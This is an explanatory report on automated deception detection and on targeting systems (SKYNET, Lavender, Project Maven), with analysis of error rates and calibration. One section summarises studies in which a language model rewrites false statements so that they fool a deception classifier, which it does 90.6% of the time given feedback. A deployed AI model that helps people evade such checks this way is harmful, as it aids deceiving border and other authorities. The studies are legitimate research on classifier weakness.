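Wording seems to be better evidence of lying than facial expressions. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis that pooled earlier results for 3,653 machine-learning models that classify statements as true or false from their wording. Their mean accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Truthful accounts tend to contain more sensory and contextual detail than invented ones. But an answer to "What is your family name?" has little room for such detail, so these results may not apply to a short border interview.

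Researchers have also built video classifiers that are much larger than Silent Talker and use sound as well as pictures. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, tested theirs on three collections of recordings. It correctly classified 73.2% of clips from a game show in which people told true or false stories, and 63.5% and 61.3% of clips in two collections of laboratory recordings. When they trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, its accuracy averaged 60.1%.

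Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, a project with several of the same researchers, obtained similar results on the same recordings:

| | Game-show stories | Laboratory, describing images | Laboratory, describing people | Average on an unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 73.2% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.6% | 57.0% |

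Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from November 2025, which scored 62.1%, 53.4% and 51.9% on the three collections. Newer models may do better, but this one was not a good lie detector despite its general ability.

Border guards meet people from many countries, so an automated lie detector needs to work across cultures. Huang and colleagues assembled 1,695 clips from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game in which three people claim the same identity and two of them are lying. A classifier trained and tested on clips from the same country was right 62.6% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the classifier was trained on clips from one country and tested on clips from another.

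They describe this as strong generalisation because accuracy fell only slightly. But two-thirds of the clips show liars, so a program that answered "deceptive" every time would score 66.7%, higher than any accuracy they report for these clips. The classifier may still have learned something about deception, since it recognised some of the truth-tellers, but these accuracies give little support for using it on travellers. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian collections are also small, with 66 and 51 clips.

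All these tests used people who lied for a game or an experiment. A smuggler facing prison may behave differently, and so may an honest refugee afraid of being sent back.

### Rewriting a lie

A liar can also prepare. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used a language model to rewrite false stories so that they would seem true. They worked from 505 short autobiographical stories. Some writers described events they remembered, while others invented a story from a summary of somebody else's experience.

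In their first experiment, the model had no information about the classifiers it had to fool. Simple rewriting reduced the accuracy of one classifier, a language model the researchers had trained for the task, from 78% to 71%. The accuracy of a simpler classifier, which counted words and short phrases, stayed at 64%.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the rewriting model which ten words or phrases most influenced the simple classifier's ratings, including "ago", "year" and "recent", and how truthful the classifier had rated each story. Accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of chance. This is a serious weakness, but the figure applies to a simple classifier and an attacker with inside information. Even before the attack, the classifier labelled more than half of the true stories as false.

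Rewriting could also fool people. Judges who rated how detailed the stories were could tell true ones from false ones slightly better than chance, until the model rewrote the false ones to pass that test.

Pfründer and colleagues then compared how well people and a language model, Llama 3.3, could fool a classifier with 78% accuracy, using stories from the same collection. Each attacker, human or model, could rewrite a story up to ten times and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. Some had to make a false story pass as true, and others had to make a true one pass as false. After exclusions, 501 sequences of attempts remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

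| Attacker | False stories that passed as true | True stories that passed as false |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Language model | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People adjusted their writing to the goal. To make a story seem false, they removed sensory detail and added words about thinking. The language model added sensory detail and removed words about thinking in both tasks, so even when told to make a true story look false, it made the story look truer. Plain paraphrasing, with no mention of deception, got 35.4% of the false stories past the classifier on a single attempt, but made only 0.8% of the true ones look false.

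An honest traveller who asks a language model to tidy up a written statement is unlikely to look like a liar as a result. But honest travellers who see no need for help are still exposed to the errors the classifier already makes. Dishonest travellers have a reason to seek help, and it often gets their statements past the classifier. As more of them use it, the classifier catches fewer liars while still flagging the same honest people, so a larger share of its alarms are false. A result of "truthful" also becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

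Pfründer and colleagues suggest that translating or summarising a false statement might have the same effect as paraphrasing it. Border officials often work from translations and summaries, so some liars could benefit without paraphrasing anything themselves.

The 90.6% probably overstates what a traveller could achieve. Few travellers would get ten attempts and see the classifier's score after each one, and the model's success rate on its first attempt was 53.8%. The experiment also tested only one classifier and only written stories. A system such as iBorderCtrl scores the face, so better wording would not change its score directly, though a rehearsed answer might change how the speaker looks.

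### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates lie detectors at borders but neither bans nor authorises them. Annex III classes "polygraphs or similar tools" for migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, "in so far as their use is permitted" under other European or national law. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives an example very close to iBorderCtrl: software that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses during an interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator". Software that only transcribes or translates the interview does not count as a lie detector under this heading.

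High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment bodies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for border systems as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if they are substantially modified later. However, those meant for public authorities, which would include most border systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

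The EU AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include a ban on most uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but this ban does not cover travellers at a border. Since August 2026, Article 50(3) has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it and to follow data protection law. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendment did not change the general date for such transparency duties.

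The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. A system like Silent Talker probably falls under that definition, so a border agency that used one today would have to tell travellers about it. The Act exempts systems from this duty if the law permits them for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, and an agency looking for smugglers might try to rely on that exemption. A classifier that analyses only the wording of a statement uses no biometric data, so the duty to inform people about emotion recognition would not cover it.

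## Scoring people from phone data: SKYNET and Lavender

Intelligence agencies can use phone network records to score whole populations without their knowledge, whereas a lie detector at a border examines one traveller at a time, and the traveller knows about it. Two such scoring programmes have become public. SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing in 2012, searched for al-Qaeda couriers among phone users in Pakistan. Lavender, an Israeli system, rated the residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, according to officers who used it in the war that began in October 2023. The Israeli military disputes that description.

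Both programmes had poor training data. The examples were people whom an intelligence service already believed to be couriers or militants. The NSA had only seven couriers to train on. Israel had many more examples, but someone who worked with Lavender's training team said that some were civil defence workers.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides dated 5 June 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts had a handful of couriers' phones and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They used metadata, such as when a phone made a call and which mast it connected to, rather than the content of calls. They searched about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers and SIM cards, that the NSA had seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan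 and Afghanistan. A selector does not always correspond to one person, since one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share a phone.

The software described each selector by 80 features of its user's routine, contacts and travel. The known couriers, for example, used more masts than most Pakistanis because they travelled more. The Intercept (2015) quotes other behaviours from a second NSA presentation, including "excessive SIM or handset swapping", "incoming calls only" and "overnight trips". Plenty of harmless people do these things, such as lorry drivers who travel overnight, or someone short of money who may only take incoming calls because the caller pays.

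The analysts first averaged the known couriers' features into a single profile and scored each phone by how closely it matched. This worked badly. They then tried a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from different random parts of the data and combines their answers. For each version, they set the threshold at which the software missed half of the couriers and measured how many randomly chosen phones it flagged:

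| Method | Examples of couriers used in training | False positive rate | Wrong flags among 55 million selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The last column is simple multiplication: $55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0018 = 99{,}000$ and $55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00008 = 4{,}400$.

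The number of couriers in Pakistan is not public. If they had 100 phones in total, the best version would have flagged 50 of them and 4,400 other phones, so about one flagged phone in 90 would have belonged to a courier. At the 0.18% false positive rate, one in 2,000 would have. Either list could have helped an analyst decide whose records to read, but would have been a terrible way to choose whom to attack.

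### What a test on seven couriers can show

To test the random forest, the analysts removed one courier at a time, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked how highly it scored the missing courier. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

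The error rates are very uncertain because there were only seven couriers. A threshold that misses half of them lies at about the middle courier's score, so the 0.18% is roughly the share of random phones that scored higher than that one courier. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers, a threshold set this way could catch anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers (a 95% interval).

The seven couriers were probably not a random sample, because they were the ones the NSA had managed to find. A courier who rarely travelled, or who borrowed other people's phones, would have been harder to find and would also have looked less like the seven.

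Ball raised another problem in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* Testing the software on the records used to train it would make the results worthless. The analysts did keep each courier out of the training data before testing on that courier. But the slides list 100,000 random selectors for training and 100,000 for testing, without making clear whether these were the same phones. If they were, the software had already been trained to treat those phones as harmless, and the false positive rate on other phones would be higher.

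The 0.008% figure is based on even less evidence, just eight phones in 100,000. Chance variation in that count alone gives a range of about 1,900 to 8,700 wrong flags in the full population. The analysts also assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. That's reasonable when couriers are so rare, although a single courier among the eight would have lowered the rate to about 0.007%.

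The improvement from 0.18% to 0.008% came from extra training examples. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Not everyone whose number appears in such a report is a courier. Because the analysts chose the examples partly for their travel, the software also learned to treat unusual travel as a sign of being a courier, whether or not it was. Their test couldn't reveal that mistake because the seven couriers also travelled a lot.

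The slides contain some evidence that the scores were informative. When the analysts ran the software on all 55 million selectors, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring ones were already under NSA surveillance, whereas a random choice would have produced 0.64 on average. A cleaner copy from the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, gives six of the top 100, against 0.13 by chance. But people can be under surveillance for reasons unrelated to carrying messages for al-Qaeda. The names visible on one slide include members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a man described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The analysts called their results preliminary and hoped that the matches meant the software would work "in the wild".

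### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone user who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore as probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either group.

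Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes from him for broadcast. A reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders has to travel to some of the same places as its couriers and may phone some of the same people. The software may therefore have measured his behaviour correctly. If so, the error was inferring that he was a courier because he behaved like one.

Letters found in bin Laden's house after his death support Zaidan's account. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and to make any other suggestions only indirectly, a strange precaution if Zaidan had been a member of al-Qaeda. In another, he worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan without his knowledge.

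Zaidan had his watch-list number before SKYNET scored him, and the slides give no evidence for the listing. The analysts presented his high score as an example of what the software could do. If the listing was wrong, they had counted a false positive as a success.

Zaidan later sued the US government, arguing that his appearance in the slides made it plausible that he was on a list of people to be killed. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the court dismissed his claim because he had not shown enough personal injury to have standing.

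No public evidence shows that SKYNET's scores led directly to strikes. The concern is reasonable because Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents show that phone data helped to identify drone targets. But the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results, and the 2012 slides describe an experiment. The second presentation, also published by The Intercept, lists the courier models as one of many inputs that analysts then sorted. The public evidence does not support the suggestion in some 2016 press reports that the software had killed thousands of innocent people. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the software more likely had an advisory role.

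### Lavender

People who say they used Lavender describe its scores leading directly to strikes. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call, and the AI Incident Database reproduces most of it.

Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, an Israeli officer who wanted approval to kill a man in his home had to gather evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, and find out where he lived and when he was there. That was possible for a few dozen commanders. After the attack, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

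Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which features those members had in common and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Abraham does not have the list of features, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

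If Lavender used features like the last two, the war itself would have made them less reliable by causing a population-wide distribution shift. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. People who fled were sleeping at new addresses, and many were using borrowed or replacement phones, so they would have resembled militants on these measures.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that Lavender had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the army assumed that the two groups had no women in their military wings.

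A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names, the most that Lavender marked, in about 206 hours. Studying each name for an hour would take one officer 18 years of full-time work. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

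The army could also have used the check to learn something about the error rate. If there were no women in the military wings, every woman Lavender marked was a known error, and a rising number of women would have suggested that the list was getting worse. There is no evidence that anyone used the check this way. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

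Officers then added the marked people to tracking systems, including one called "Where's Daddy?". The software followed thousands of people at once and, when one of them entered his family home, alerted an officer, who could then mark the home for bombing. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Officers also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so wrongly marking one person could lead to the deaths of a family in which nobody was a fighter.

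Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine "did it coldly". Another argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth the time. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli officers choosing targets by hand in that war, so B.'s comparison is untested.

The officers' accounts also differ on how long this lasted. One said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants' homes after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the permissive rules on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. So although Lavender marked 37,000 people, it is unknown how many of them the army attacked as a result.

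### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. They denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack.

IDF (2024), a longer explanation last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises data about members of armed groups. Under the IDF's procedures, nobody may identify a target from Lavender alone. The procedures require an analyst to examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander to decide whether to strike. The IDF says that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

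One of the two disagreements here is about whether the software makes predictions. Israeli officers had said a good deal about this before the war. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The lecture is strong evidence that Israel had this kind of software, but weaker evidence that it was Lavender, because the officer did not name it.

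The IDF and Abraham's sources also disagree about how thoroughly people checked the results. The IDF describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination but officers under pressure reduced it to 20 seconds. Outsiders could settle the matter only with records of individual targets, which the IDF has not released.

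### Learning from a list of suspects

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples of both categories, in this case militants and non-militants. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes to be militants, but it mostly does not know who else is one. Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the 2023 lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, which is designed for this situation. The software learns to distinguish the people on the list from everyone else, then searches for others who resemble them. SKYNET's analysts did much the same when they treated 100,000 random phones as harmless.

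The difficulty is that the software learns who is on the list, which may differ from who is a militant. For a person with features $x$,

$P(\text{listed}\mid x) = c(x)\,P(\text{militant}\mid x) + d(x)\,P(\text{civilian}\mid x)$

where $c(x)$ is the chance that a militant with those features is on the list and $d(x)$ is the chance that a civilian with those features is on it by mistake. If no civilians are on the list and every militant is equally likely to be on it, then $d$ is zero and $c$ is a constant. A ranking by the software's score is then also a ranking by the chance of being a militant, and the method works well.

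Neither condition is likely to have held in Gaza. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so $c$ was probably higher for senior ones. The software would have learned mainly what senior militants' records looked like and then searched for junior ones. Its scores would also partly reflect how likely Israeli intelligence was to have noticed a person.

The mistakes in $d$ are more dangerous. A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Their jobs include rescuing people from damaged buildings, so they phone colleagues at all hours and travel to places that have just been bombed. Software that has learned to count them as militants will give high scores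 to other people with similar records, including people with no connection to Hamas.

More data would not correct this, because the errors in the labels are all in the same direction. Random errors tend to average out as the number of examples grows, but these would remain, and the software would learn the wrong definition more precisely.

It's also unclear who should count as a member of Hamas. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the definition covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or a former member. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the people who labelled Lavender's training data used definitions that broad, the software would have learned them too.

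### What the 10% error means

The army checked a sample of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 10% were wrongly marked, which means a positive predictive value of about 90%. The 10% is not a false positive rate, because it is a share of the people Lavender marked.

The difference is large. Suppose that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants. A false positive rate of 10% would mean 226,000 wrongly marked people, about six times as many as were on the whole list. If instead 10% of the 37,000 marked people were harmless, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, or 0.16% of all harmless residents. That false positive rate is close to the 0.18% in one of SKYNET's tests, yet almost every phone that SKYNET flagged would have been a false alarm. Bayes' rule explains the contrast, because SKYNET's targets were much rarer. Militants make up one in 58 of Gaza's residents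 in this example, whereas 100 courier phones would be one in 550,000 of the Pakistani selectors.

Abraham does not give the exact size of the sample. If it was 300 people, of whom 30 were wrongly marked, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion (the Wilson interval) gives

$\dfrac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.07 \text{ to } 0.14$

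with $\hat p = 0.1$, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Applied to 37,000 people, that is about 2,600 to 5,100 wrongly marked. The size of the sample is therefore not the main weakness of the check. A few hundred names are enough for a rough estimate, provided that the sample represents the list and the checkers know the right answers.

The sample may not have represented the later list, because the threshold moved. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the definition of an operative was broader the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a larger share of them will be harmless. If the checkers drew their sample from a list of 20,000 people with an error of 10%, and officers later lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, of whom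 30% were harmless, the full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 harmless people, an error of 19%. These numbers are invented, but lowering the threshold will raise the error whenever the scores carry any information.

The checkers may also have misclassified people. Abraham reports that they checked each person's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a civil defence worker could count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have approved the errors the software had learned from it. Suppose they recorded 30 errors in a sample of 300, but 45 of the 270 people they confirmed were police officers and civil defence workers. The true error rate would be 75 in 300, or 25%, which is 9,250 people on a list of 37,000.

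B. took the 10% to mean people who were not in the military wing at all. He may be right, since he used the system and Abraham's description of the check is brief. But the true share of such people could also be 20% or more, and no published evidence shows which figure is correct.

### A phone in someone else's pocket

The army can attack the wrong person even when the target's file is correct. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking the militant's file would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because the file does describe a militant. Abraham's sources also mention people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant.

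Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", but could not confirm further technical details. The organization considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Estimates based on phone masts are coarse, and Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity and damaged much of its phone network. Officers told Abraham that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

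The army also used phones to judge where civilians were. Its evacuation monitoring tool divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each block. The dangerous error here is missing civilians who are present, rather than wrongly marking them as militants, as Lavender could. If a family's phones run out of power, the tool stops counting them, and a commander may conclude that the block is nearly empty. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system, which the military had apparently published online by accident. The population figures in it matched a census about ten years old.

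### Reporting since 2024

Later accounts focus more on how the army used these systems than on how accurate they were. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, gives a cautious summary of the reporting, in which Lavender helped to create profiles of people whom others then analysed and might strike. The Jerusalem Post describes a debate among senior Israeli officers about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF replied that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but gave no figures.

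In 2026 Abraham returned to the subject with Rachel Szor in the film *NAZA*, which won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice film festival. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA*, reports that Israel's prime minister responded by ordering the investigation and prosecution of soldiers who appear in the film. The order suggests the government accepts that they served, but it doesn't confirm their claims about the software. Five days after that report, the IDF updated its explanation, which still denies that Lavender selects targets.

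*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That conclusion is about how the system works, so it would not depend on whether the error rate was 10% or 25%.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a Turkish summary of the investigation, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000. By the 35th day the army had announced 15,000.

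Those totals cover all targets, including buildings that another system, the Gospel, helped select, so they don't show how many people died because of a Lavender score. They are consistent with B.'s account of constant pressure for more targets, which he said was the reason for the lower thresholds. The only public figure for Lavender's accuracy appears to be the 90% from the first weeks of the war.

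## Project Maven: image recognition in unfamiliar conditions

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects, such as trucks, in drone video. It is the best-documented military attempt to automate this task, which should be easier than recognising militants from phone records. Maven's reported accuracy has ranged from about 80% to about 10%, and it fell most in places that looked different from its training footage.

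The Pentagon discloses little about the project. Most of the public information comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026.

### Boxes, labels and confidences

American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

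To train software for this job, people draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it. A neural network learns from these examples and then draws its own boxes on new images, giving each one a label such as "truck" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator sees only the boxes whose confidence reaches a threshold.

A single model might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that the project's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The earliest models were trained on civilian pictures and could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake. Manson says in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that these models mistook trees for people, rocks for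 buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

Maven's first users were special operations troops in Somalia, and they disliked it. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so the box around an object disappeared whenever the software's confidence fell below a threshold and reappeared when it rose. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) records Manson's account of how this flickering distracted the analysts. The designers also had to choose between outlining an object with a box and covering it with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the operators disconnected the software. They returned to it after a Maven contractor helped them, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had missed.

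Maven later processed satellite images too. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Maven's detections now feed into the Maven Smart System, a platform that US forces use to plan strikes.

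A label identifies an object, but not who is inside it or what they intend to do. Even a perfect detector would give the same label to a van carrying rockets and a van carrying olives.

### Reported accuracy

The first reports were encouraging. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week into combat trials on video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Later accounts are less favourable:

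| Place | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, first trials | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a detector's "accuracy" can mean either the share of real objects it finds or the share of its detections that are correct.

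False detections add up when software searches a large area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Suppose that 1,000 square kilometres contained 100 tanks and the software found 60 of them. At that rate, it would also produce 10,000 false detections, about 167 for every tank it found, and people would have to reject nearly all of them.

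According to figures published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in bad conditions. Software is still faster, and people using it may do better than either alone. An Army colonel says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* that AI cut one targeting process from as long as five hours to one hour and improved accuracy.

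No newer comparison between Maven and human analysts appears to be public. Image recognition has improved since these tests, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the current version performs.

### Jungle, snow and broken tanks

The collapse in the Philippines is a clear case of distribution shift. The models had learned from footage of people and vehicles on dusty yellow ground, but the background there was green jungle. If nearly every truck in the training images stands on pale ground, a network can reduce its errors by relying partly on the contrast between the truck and the ground. This shortcut does not reduce accuracy in a desert, so testing on more desert footage would not reveal it.

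In Ukraine in 2022, Project Maven's models could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to distinguish intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so commanders could not use them to judge whether an attack had worked. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had the software companies retrain their models, sometimes overnight. Detection rates recovered, but the retraining took time and depended on a long line of tanks that analysts could confidently identify. An army that meets a new kind of vehicle in the first hours of a war will have few images of it to train on.

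### Ninety per cent confident, 25% right

Low accuracy is less dangerous if the operator knows about it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a case in which software's high confidence hid its low accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described the test in December 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

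A classifier is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$

To measure departures from this, testers sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \dfrac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$

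where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs. If all the Air Force program's outputs had a confidence of 90%, its error would be $|0.25-0.90|=0.65$. A commander who believed the scores would expect ten wrong answers in 100 and get 75. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would not have helped, because the wrong answers would have passed too.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be a poor recogniser, but its operators would know to check every result.

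Engineers can often correct overconfidence by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. With two categories, a constant of 2 turns a confidence of 90% into 75%. But a constant chosen for one sensor and viewing angle may be badly wrong for another.

Calibration can fail even if the objects look exactly the same as before. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test images are tanks, and the software is right about 90% of the vehicles to which it gives a 90% chance of being a tank. In odds, the image has moved the chance from 1:1 to 9:1, so it counts as ninefold evidence. In a town where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the same evidence gives

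$\dfrac{1}{99}\times 9=\dfrac{1}{11}$

or a probability of about 8%. The screen would still show 90%.

### Why unfamiliar images can go undetected

One might expect a network's confidence to fall when it processes something new. The usual way of calculating confidence doesn't ensure this. A network that chooses between several labels produces a raw score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

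$p_k=\dfrac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$

The probabilities must add up to 1 across the labels the network already has. If the raw scores for bus, truck and building are 5, 2 and 1, the probability of a bus is 94%. If a strange image lowers all three scores by 4, to 1, −2 and −3, every label has much less support, but the probability of a bus is still 94% because only the differences between scores matter. Detectors usually have an extra category for background, which helps with familiar backgrounds, but an unfamiliar cloud may still score higher as a bus than as background.

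Extreme inputs can raise a model's confidence. In logistic regression with no constant term, an input whose weighted sum is 2 gets a score of 0.88. Multiplying every feature by five, which may put the input far outside the training data, raises the score to 0.99995.

Engineers have several ways to detect unfamiliar images. The simplest is to send an image to a person when the network's confidence is low, but that would have missed the Air Force program's errors, which it made with high confidence. Another is to train several networks and look for images on which they disagree. This works when the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same desert footage may all rely on the same shortcut.

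A third method uses the numbers that the network computes internally before it chooses a label. If $h$ is the list of these numbers for a new image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance over the training images, then

$d^2=(h-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$

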